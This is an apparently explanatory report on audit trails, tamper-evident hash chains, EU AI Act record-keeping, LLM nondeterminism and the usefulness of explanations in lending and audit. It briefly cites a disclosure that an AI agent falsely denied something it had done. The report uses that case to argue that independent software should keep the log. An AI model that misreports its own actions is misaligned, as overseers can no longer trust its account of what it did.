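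Entries about individual steps aren't enough if the fault lies in how the company set up the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live, what its prompts and settings were, who approved its release and whether anyone had waived a control. This information is often scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and waivers in the same log as the technical events, with the reasons and any conditions.

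It is less clear whether a log should include the model's chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and may contain private information, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to store it. But the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms that use AI in their own work, suggests showing users the chain of thought so that they interpret outputs correctly. A lender could store it where the contract allows, but should label it as text the model wrote, since it can omit what influenced the answer.

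### Four lines about one complaint

Here is what the agent's log might look like, with invented details. The last column contains toy hashes.

| Line | Time | Event | Version or permission | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Agent receives complaint 7731 | Agent 2.1, prompt 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Agent opens the refusal record: credit model 3.2, income €0, score 480 | May read applicants' files | 60 |
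| 3 | 09:14:21 | Agent retrieves page 12 of the complaints manual and drafts a reply upholding the refusal because of low income | May not send replies without approval | 55 |
| 4 | 09:14:29 | Employee 208 approves the reply and the system sends it | May approve replies | 05 |

An auditor can see from these lines that the agent already had the false income figure when it drafted the reply, and that the employee approved the reply eight seconds later. That is hardly long enough to read a letter and check a file, but the employee may already have known the case.

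| What the auditor wants to know | Does the log show it? |
|---|---|
| The order of events | Yes |
| Which agent, prompt and credit model ran | Yes, if the software records its own version correctly |
| Who approved the reply | It shows whose account did, but not whether that person read the file |
| Why the agent upheld the refusal | No |
| Whether the applicant had also phoned the branch | No, because nobody recorded the call here |

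Ojewale and colleagues also point out that an audit trail can show the order of events without showing that one caused another. The agent opened a record with an income of €0 and then cited low income, so the false figure probably led to the reply. But the agent might have upheld the refusal whatever the record contained. To find out, the lender would have to run the agent again with the correct income.

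Asking the agent what it did isn't a safe alternative to a log. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done. Separate software should therefore write the log, and the agent should not have permission to change it.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone at the lender might want to replace the €0 in line 2 with the applicant's real income, to hide the broken data feed. A hash chain makes such a change detectable:

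1. The software writes each entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
2. It adds the previous entry's hash to the new entry and calculates a new hash from both.
3. It stores that hash, and uses it again when it writes the next entry.
4. An auditor later recalculates every hash from the first entry onwards and looks for one that doesn't match.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which nobody could work out by hand for a long text. The example uses a much simpler rule: multiply the previous hash by 7, add a number that stands for the entry's content, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the four entries have the numbers 14, 62, 35 and 20, and the change to the income turns 62 into 63.

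| Line | Original log | With line 2 changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 0 + 14 = 14, so the hash is 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 7 × 14 + 62 = 160, so 60 | 7 × 14 + 63 = 161, so 61 |
| 3 | 7 × 60 + 35 = 455, so 55 | 7 × 61 + 35 = 462, so 62 |
| 4 | 7 × 55 + 20 = 405, so 05 | 7 × 62 + 20 = 454, so 54 |

If the culprit changes only the income, the auditor calculates a hash of 61 for line 2 but finds 60 in the log. If the culprit also corrects that hash, the hash in line 3 no longer matches.

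However, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash to the end and produce a new, error-free chain. The lender can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call anchoring. If the auditor received 05 by email on the evening of the complaint, she will notice that the rewritten log ends in 54. The email reveals nothing about the applicant, because it contains only a hash.

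Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a log of 10,000 simulated events, tampering with it at ten positions. The chain alone caught altered and deleted entries at nine of the ten. It missed the last entry because no later hash depended on it. Storing a combined hash for each batch of entries caught tampering there too. Only anchoring exposed a forked log, where the operator keeps two versions that are each consistent and shows people whichever one suits. The results for the chain must also assume that the culprit doesn't recalculate the later hashes, although an insider could easily do so. A lender whose own staff are under suspicion therefore needs anchoring.

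All of this takes little time or storage. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to an unprotected list, but still handled about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. The delay is negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for an LLM to respond.

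Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost only $2.30 on a low-cost public blockchain but $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Most lenders don't need a blockchain. The researchers think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and a commercial timestamping service may be simpler when both sides already trust it. A blockchain is mainly useful when two companies in a dispute have never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

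A hash chain protects only what the software has already written. If a hacker takes over the lender's server and feeds false entries into the log, the chain will preserve them just as it preserves true ones. Entries written since the last anchor can also still be changed, so a lender that anchors once a day leaves up to a day's entries exposed.

### What the AI Act requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. For credit scoring, this duty begins in December 2027. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Mishcon, the logs must record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

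The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A lender has to decide for itself which events are relevant to the three purposes. These articles don't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

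Both the provider and the deployer must keep logs. Bauer Group's draft compliance page, *Record-Keeping*, gives the minimum for deployers under Article 26(6) as six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Each must keep only the logs under its control, so a lender whose agent runs on a provider's servers might have no logs and no duty to keep any. Its contract should give it a copy. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

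Six months is probably too short a time for a lender to keep its logs. An applicant refused in January may not learn until September that other people received the wrong reasons, and by then the lender could lawfully have deleted the evidence unless another law required the lender to keep it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody really exercised. The wording of Article 12 doesn't clearly require more than such logs, but the four-line log would be more useful if it also recorded whether employee 208 had opened the applicant's file before approving the reply.

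Technical standards should eventually make the duty more specific. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, covers the logging capabilities a system needs and how to organise the information. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage. The European standard matters because it links the technical work to the Act, and companies that follow such standards can be presumed to comply.

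Germany's standards body, DIN, now calls the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its *Artificial intelligence* project page, but still lists the European version as a final draft. An earlier catalogue entry, iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gave June 2027 as the planned European publication date. If that date holds, lenders will have less than six months to adapt their logs before the duty begins.

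### Can anyone run the decision again?

An auditor who doubts a log entry could give the same input to the same model and compare the new output with the logged one. This should work for the lender's credit model, which makes no random choices, but it often fails for an LLM.

Part of the reason is the random choice of words, which the lender can prevent by setting the software's "temperature" to zero, so that it always takes the most likely word. But the output may still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports asking a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences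 followed.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A server processes requests from many customers together, and its software arranges the additions differently depending on the number of requests. The lender's output can therefore depend on how busy the provider is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

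A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The most common answer about Feynman appeared only 78 times, so two runs would match less than 8% of the time. A one-word label such as "irregular" should repeat far more reliably, unless the model was close to choosing the other label.

Thinking Machines solved the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order however many requests it was handling, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, answering 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with an improved component.

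Later researchers have measured this slowdown more widely and reduced it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable mode of SGLang, a popular program for running LLMs, and found that it processed 24–36% less text in the same time. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the mode slowed all of them, and the server's total output fell by more than half. The paper's alternative generates text at full speed, then rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes anything that doesn't match. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check. In one test where 2% of requests needed the check, the median response time rose by only 3%. A lender could use the check when classifying applicants' income and leave it off for marketing copy.

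*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods cut the output of larger models by up to 74%. Its method pads every group of requests to the same size while the model generates text, and produced 15–324% more output than the existing methods. It suits busy servers, because on a quiet one most of the work goes into padding.

These methods help less with audits than the results suggest. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the model, settings, hardware and software are the same, and an auditor who reruns a decision two years later may not have that hardware. Their practical test compared at most eight tokens per answer, although they also give a proof. A lender that uses a model through a provider's interface can't install any of these methods itself.

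Agents add a further difficulty because their actions change the data they work with. Suppose the lender has corrected the applicant's income to €2,900. If the auditor restarts the agent, it will read the corrected file and may recommend approval. It might also send her a second letter. The auditor instead has to disconnect the agent's tools and feed it the results stored in the log, which is possible only if the lender kept the full results as well as their hashes.

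When a provider retires a model, customers who reached it only through an interface can't rerun it. The log can still show what the model wrote in the applicant's case, but the lender can no longer test whether a different income would have changed the answer. Providers may also replace a version, and some don't disclose how they retire old ones. The FRC advises audit firms to monitor third-party updates and control whether those updates reach their own systems. A lender should also ask for notice of retirement, so that it can finish tests for open complaints while the model is still available. If the model is open-weight, the lender can keep a copy of the weights and the software that ran them.

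### Privacy, volume and logs that nobody reads

A complete log of complaints would contain applicants' finances, their letters and details of how quickly each employee works. Storing hashes instead of the text reduces the risk, but a plain hash doesn't hide a short value. Anyone who has the hash of a monthly income could hash every whole number of euros up to 20,000 and find the match almost instantly. The software should therefore mix a secret key into such hashes.

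Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full text outside the chain and encrypt each entry with its own key. This would let the lender show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. The protection is weaker against a court order, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can work out the key for every entry in it. To delete an applicant's data, the lender can destroy the keys to those entries, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain of hashes intact. It is uncertain whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR. If the lender loses the text by accident, the hash proves only that some text existed.

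The volume of data is a problem mainly for very large operators. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a run with 1,000 recorded steps produces about half a megabyte of audit records, so a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte. Our lender might handle 300 complaints a day at 50 steps each. That would produce 15,000 entries, or about 8 megabytes, a day and roughly 1.4 gigabytes over six months. Storing the full text of letters and files would take more space, but even at 20 kilobytes per step, six months' worth would fit on a laptop.

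Finding the right log entry is harder than storing it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for a particular safety check, they got 79 results, of which one was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The incidents were simulated and the researchers chose the questions themselves, so real investigators might see a smaller improvement.

If nobody reads a log until someone complains, it can help settle the complaint but can't prevent it. The lender could use software to check every new entry against a few simple rules, flagging cases where the application form gives an income but the model received zero, or where an employee approved a reply in under ten seconds. The first rule would have caught the broken data feed on the day it failed, before the applicant had any reason to complain. An auditor could also read a random sample each month,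 although few of the organisations in the Lancaster University survey gave auditors the access they would need.

### When the company under audit controls the log

The lender decides what its software records, which is a more serious weakness than tampering. Anchoring can show that nobody has rewritten the log since the last anchor, but not that the log was complete to begin with. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise completeness. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, no later check of the log will reveal it.

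The lender can make the recorder harder to bypass by routing every tool through it and giving the agent no passwords of its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest also running the recorder on hardware that can certify which software it is running, so an outsider could check that nobody had switched the recording off. They have not yet built this, and a stolen certification key would defeat it.

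An auditor can also test coverage by comparing the log with records the lender doesn't control. Suppose the lender's printing company billed it for 412 replies to complaints in November, while the log contains 409. At least three letters went out without an entry. The auditor can ask the company for copies and find out who or what sent the unlogged letters.

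## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A lender can keep a complete log and calculate an explanation correctly, yet still not help the person who reads it. In most experiments, people who see an explanation with the AI's recommendation make only slightly better decisions than people who see the recommendation alone. Explanations also often make people more willing to accept a recommendation, even when it is wrong.

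Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. Our lender's explanations have four kinds of reader, who each have something different to do:

| Reader | What they must be able to do afterwards | How the lender could test this |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Contest a mistake, or change something and reapply | Send volunteers letters that contain known errors and count the challenges |
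| Employee overseeing the model | Override it when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right | Mix cases with known answers into the employee's work |
| Auditor | Test whether the lender's account is true | Ask her to reproduce a sample of the stated reasons |
| Director | Hold managers to account | Check whether the board's questions led to any changes |

Asking readers whether they found the explanation helpful is cheaper, but it can give the wrong answer.

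### Can applicants spot a mistake?

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant test for our lender in *Credit where credit is due*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. They showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications each. Participants imagined they were the applicant, decided whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision, and earned money for correct answers. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had received incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed.

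Each participant received one of four explanations: an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, a list of the features that mattered, both, or both plus the exact rule. On average, people judged best with the overview of the data. Those who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident in their ability to judge its decisions, but their judgements were worse. The researchers suggest that seeing the logic may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule, when they should be asking whether the rule makes sense.

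The overview helped people challenge faulty logic but made them worse at noticing incorrect data, possibly because they had more to read. Everyone in the experiment received some explanation, so the results don't show whether any of the four explanations is better than none. The algorithm was much simpler than a real lender's.

Still, the results suggest that a letter to the applicant whose income reached the model as zero should start with the most important figures, because she might miss the error in a long list of data. The letter could ask her to check them: "We used a monthly income of €0. Is this correct?" She can answer immediately, but an employee without her payslips can't.

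### "We would have approved your loan if..."

A counterfactual is useful advice if the applicant can change the feature in a reasonable time and the lender will still apply the same model and cut-off when she reapplies. "If you owed €3,000 less" may meet the first condition. If the counterfactual is "if you had been in your job for two more years", she can only wait. "If you were 35" is useless as advice, but it might be what she needs to challenge the decision as discriminatory.

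If the lender sets its software to consider only features that people can change, a letter to a 26-year-old might recommend paying off debt without mentioning that her age, or something closely tied to it, lowered her score more than the debt did. The lender should therefore run separate searches for advice and for reasons, and label the results separately.

The advice in a refusal letter can be correct when the lender sends it but out of date by the time the applicant has followed it. Suppose she scored 480 against a cut-off of 500, and would have scored 503 with €3,000 less debt. She spends ten months paying off that amount, but in the meantime the lender raises the cut-off to 520 and refuses her again. Replacing the model can have the same effect, since a counterfactual that works on one model often fails on another.

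The lender could warn applicants that its criteria may change, or it could promise to approve an applicant who meets the counterfactual's conditions within six months, if nothing else about her circumstances gets worse. The promise would reduce the lender's flexibility, but the applicant could then rely on the letter when making plans.

Research on counterfactuals provides little evidence about this use. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) and found that counterfactuals had practically no effect (−0.02 standard deviations) on accuracy compared with AI advice alone. But those studies measured how well people classified cases, whereas a refused applicant wants to know whether she will get the loan next time. Applicants may also infer more from a counterfactual than it supports. *Explanation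 Navigator* (2026) examines how lay people misread counterfactuals about a credit card limit decision and proposes a conversational guide to correct these misreadings.

### Employees who can override the model

Many companies rely on an employee to catch the model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see how the model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which was simple enough to read.

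People who saw a formula with only two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped. The study also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the prediction was far too high because the formula added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The formula was the model itself, so the explanation was perfectly faithful, and the problem must have been in how people used it.

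The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

Earlier studies had seemed more encouraging, because people with an AI's advice and explanations did better than people working alone. But the employee's job makes sense only if the employee and the AI can do better together than either does alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in those earlier studies the AI alone would have done better than the pair. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%.

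Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 participants. On beer reviews, people working alone correctly judged whether the review was positive 82% of the time, and the AI did so 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%, not a real difference. On two of the three tasks, this kind of explanation made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, because it persuaded them to agree with it.

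Haag's results suggest that this is typical. Across studies with 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Compared with no help at all, AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

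LLMs can write explanations that read much better than a list of features, but this may make the problem worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. Participants relied on the AI more, and their reliance rose at least as much when its predictions were wrong as when they were correct. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) studied an AI agent that wrote justifications for departing from a fraud model's verdict. It concluded that a coherent rationale was a source of misplaced confidence. If an LLM writes the summary that employee 208 reads before approving a reply, the summary's fluency is no reason to approve the reply faster.

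### When employees would rather not know

An explanation can't help an employee who doesn't look at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose an explanation. In one version that emphasised fairness checks, people who earned a bonus when loans were repaid were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people on neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when the explanations contained no information about race or gender.

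When participants did learn that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, they were more likely to override it. The explanation served its purpose when people saw it, but those with a financial reason to avoid seeing it tended to do so. A lender that pays its reviewers based on loan performance shouldn't make the explanation optional.

Chan also found that people don't recognise when an explanation would be useful. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said what they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, the label was probably wrong. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose only when the researchers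 guided them through this reasoning.

Studies of working professionals mostly examine AI advice in general, not explanations. In an EU Policy Lab (2025) experiment, HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that small-business loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more "soft" information, such as an impression of the owner that doesn't fit in a database. To use such knowledge, an officer needs to know what the model left out, and a ranking of the features it used doesn't show that.

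### Specialists can misread explanations too

Data scientists can also miss problems when given explanations, even though they build these models. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 of them at a large technology company a model that predicted people's incomes, along with charts from either SHAP or a more readable type of model. The researchers had planted common problems. For instance, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced an odd spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

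On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of six problems, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others, but were no less likely to consider it ready for use. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, although all had access to a tutorial.

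Auditors may make the opposite error and discount advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found that when a specialist's explanation was less specific, auditors thought less about the evidence and their judgements suggested algorithm aversion. Yamoah (2026) cites a survey by Caseware, a company that sells audit software, in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement.

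An auditor who can run the model can make more specific findings than any explanation offers. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) shows that in typical modern settings, an auditor who has only the decisions and their explanations can't verify explanations of single decisions. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consultancy Protiviti see explanation tools as a way for internal auditors to check transparency, oversight and fairness. That is plausible if the auditor operates the tools herself.

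### Are the explanations just badly designed?

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments tested poor ones, and so don't show that better ones would fail. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' pilot study asked for better explanations. Other studies have found that explanations help, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024).

Researchers have tested this reply by varying the explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, where the explanations were highlighted phrases, having a researcher choose the phrases instead of the AI did not significantly improve accuracy. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on features, on similar examples and on both, and none led people to rely on the AI more appropriately than advice without an explanation did. Haag found no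 significant difference between types of explanation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of studies in which explanations highlighted the important parts of an image, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the features of the explanation had surprisingly little effect.

Changing the task that accompanies the explanation looks more promising. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people corrected a readable model better when they made their own estimates before seeing it. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.

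Feedback that tells people the right answers may matter most. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies, comparing people who worked with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they had both, it did 0.3 better, though the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten studies gave feedback, and none randomly varied it, so something else about those ten could explain the difference. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, people received feedback after every answer and beat the AI with or without explanations.

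The reply is partly right, but better wording or charts probably won't be enough. Our lender would also struggle to provide feedback, because a loan can take years to go bad, and an employee who upholds a refusal never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender could instead give her past cases and show her the outcome after each one.

### What a board can use

The evidence on directors is mostly from surveys, which suggest that many boards have a limited understanding of AI. There is little reason to expect directors to read a SHAP chart better than Kaur and colleagues' data scientists did, even after a training course. But directors are used to questioning figures about outcomes. Here is a page our lender's board might receive for November, with invented numbers:

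| Item | Result | What a director might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers the model would refuse | 7.4%, up from 6.2% | Has the model changed, or have our customers? |
| Refusals that employees reversed on review | 18 of 600 (3%) | Is the model usually right, or do staff just agree with it? |
| Planted errors that employees caught | 19 of 50 (38%) | Why did they miss the others? |
| Complaints that led to a reversal | 62 of 412 (15%) | Why did our own review not catch these? |
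| Incidents | Income recorded as zero for nine days | Have we contacted everyone affected? |
| Explanations | Three refusal letters, each with a rerun of the model | Could the applicant have spotted a mistake from this? |

The override rate is easy to misread on its own. A director might take 3% as a sign that the model rarely makes mistakes. But employees caught only 38% of the errors that the lender had deliberately planted. If they catch real errors at the same rate, and all 18 reversals were correct, the 600 refusals contained about 47 errors:

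*18 / 0.38 ≈ 47*

About 29 people would then have received a wrong refusal that an employee had reviewed and approved. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 planted cases, and the true total could be from about 35 to 70. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. But a director can ask the head of lending what happened to those people without knowing how the model works.

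If the catch rate is low, the board should find out whether employees lack information, time or power. TechDispatch (2025) lists several assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and the means to override the system. A better explanation tool won't help a lender's employees catch more errors if they have eight seconds per case or a manager who discourages reversals.

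## When is an approximate explanation good enough, and when is a simpler model needed?

An approximate explanation of a model is good enough when the person who receives it can check it against other evidence and loses little if it is wrong. This is usually true for an auditor following up an odd accounting entry. Because it usually isn't true for a refused loan applicant, there is a good case for using a model that people can read directly for decisions such as lending, as long as it predicts about as well as a more complex one.

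### Auditors and the odd journal entries

The FRC writes the UK's governance code and also regulates auditors, and it has given auditors much more guidance on explainable AI than it has given boards. Its *AI in Audit* guidance, from June 2025, covers tools that audit firms use in their own work. The FRC defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, as opposed to its inner mechanics. It expects a firm to document how it made each tool "appropriately explainable", and accepts that the right level depends on what the tool is for. For tools built on neural networks, it accepts approximate or post-hoc explanations of how inputs influence outputs.

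The FRC illustrates this with a hypothetical audit firm that builds a tool to look for fraud in the journals of a listed retailer. A journal is an entry in a company's accounts, with a date, a description, a value and the accounts it affects. Auditors usually filter journals by fixed rules, such as selecting those posted at certain times, but the tool looks for subtler oddities.

The firm is choosing between two models, both of which the FRC considers acceptable. One uses statistical techniques that adapt to each set of journals and need no training. The other is a neural network that learns the retailer's usual patterns from its current and past data, then flags departures from them. With either model, the firm wants auditors to see which features of a journal did most to make it look unusual, because this helps them decide what to investigate. The neural network doesn't provide this information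 by itself, so the firm would add a technique such as SHAP or LIME. The firm accepts that these techniques describe how the network's outputs depend on its inputs, not what happens inside it.

The firm also keeps some of its old rules. The AI finds only what is unusual, so if the retailer had always posted certain payments to the wrong account, the tool might not flag them.

In the retailer's audit, the tool flags some journals because their value is uncommon for that description at that time of posting. The auditors check the values, find them correct, and then suspect that the journals the tool *didn't* flag are the strange ones. As an invented illustration, suppose 40 journals are described as "shop rent", five for about £20,000 and 35 for about £200. The tool flags the five, which are real rents, while the other 35 are cleaning bills mislabelled as rent. In the FRC's example, too, the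 unflagged journals have the wrong descriptions but the transactions are genuine, and the auditors conclude that there was no fraud.

If the auditors had received only a list of suspicious journal entries, they might have approved the five rent entries and stopped. The explanation could be useful without being exact because they could compare it with the invoices, but it had to be roughly right. If the software had cited the time of posting instead of the value, they might have investigated timestamps and never looked at the cleaning bills. The example shows what the regulator accepts, but it isn't evidence of how well such tools work.

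### What the firm records centrally

The FRC doesn't expect every audit file to contain the tool's full history. The firm keeps most of it in one place, and the audit team records how it used the tool on that client:

| Subject | Central record | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and when it is suitable | Why the team considered it suitable here |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version used, unless controls allow only the latest approved one |
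| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and why the firm may use them | What data or prompts the team entered, and how it ensured the data were complete and accurate |
| Reliability | Governance and certification, including tests | Evidence that the firm approved the tool |
| Explanation and use | How the firm made the tool appropriately explainable | How the outputs affected further work or conclusions |

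The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the tool's documentation belongs in the central record. The FRC also expects less documentation where auditors check every output against its cited source, because they depend less on the tool.

A firm that bought the tool may have to use whatever the supplier will disclose to judge whether it is explainable enough. The firm may also rely on an independent opinion that the tool works as intended. The guidance isn't prescriptive, and the FRC still assesses firms only against the auditing and quality management standards.

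### Confidence in tools that are harder to explain

The FRC's March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI relies less on explanations. An audit firm usually can't examine an LLM's training data and may not be able to evaluate its internal logic. The FRC doesn't rule out LLMs because of this, but it expects the firm to consider more testing. Confidence in the output comes from system design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review.

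If an AI tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central tests are a less reliable guide to the outputs they will get, so more review may be needed. The FRC allows a firm to tolerate more faulty outputs from an AI procedure if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion would still be lower than with the alternatives.

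The firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising contracts doesn't extend to judging whether a provision is large enough. Tests should cover ordinary and unusual cases, known weaknesses such as overconfidence, and varied material, because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will fail. A significant update or a new use is a reason to certify the tool again.

One FRC example is an LLM that summarises a client's board minutes. Software divides the minutes into segments with fixed identifiers, and the LLM must cite a segment for everything it includes. It summarises each meeting, then looks for themes across all of them and combines the results. An auditor can compare any cited segment with the summary, but to find omissions she has to read some of the minutes herself.

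This works because the summary can be checked against the minutes. A lender has no such source to check a refusal against, and tests on past loans can't show that a particular refusal was right.

### What bank supervisors expect

Most guidance on model risk management implies that a bank should be able to explain its models, even though it doesn't use the word "explainability". Directors can't challenge a model, and validators can't judge whether its design is sound, unless somebody can explain it.

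In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. Validators should still assess whether a model is conceptually sound. Where evaluating its theory is impractical, they can use "interpretability measures" or compare it with other models, but the agencies don't specify which measures or how good they must be. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they may if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

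The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its handbook on the subject at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that handbook as explicitly requiring banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The agencies also said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. Applicants who are refused credit still have a right to specific reasons, because that right comes from lending law.

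In its 2023 principles, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex. Complex models usually get a higher risk rating and therefore more frequent and intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. Under Canada's 2023 draft guideline, validators were expected to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand a model. The Canadian supervisor finalised the guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027.

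Singapore's new guidelines, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued in October 2026, are broader, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the oversight duties apply from October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls from October 2028. In the draft that Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes, the level of explainability depended on how risky the institution judged the use to be.

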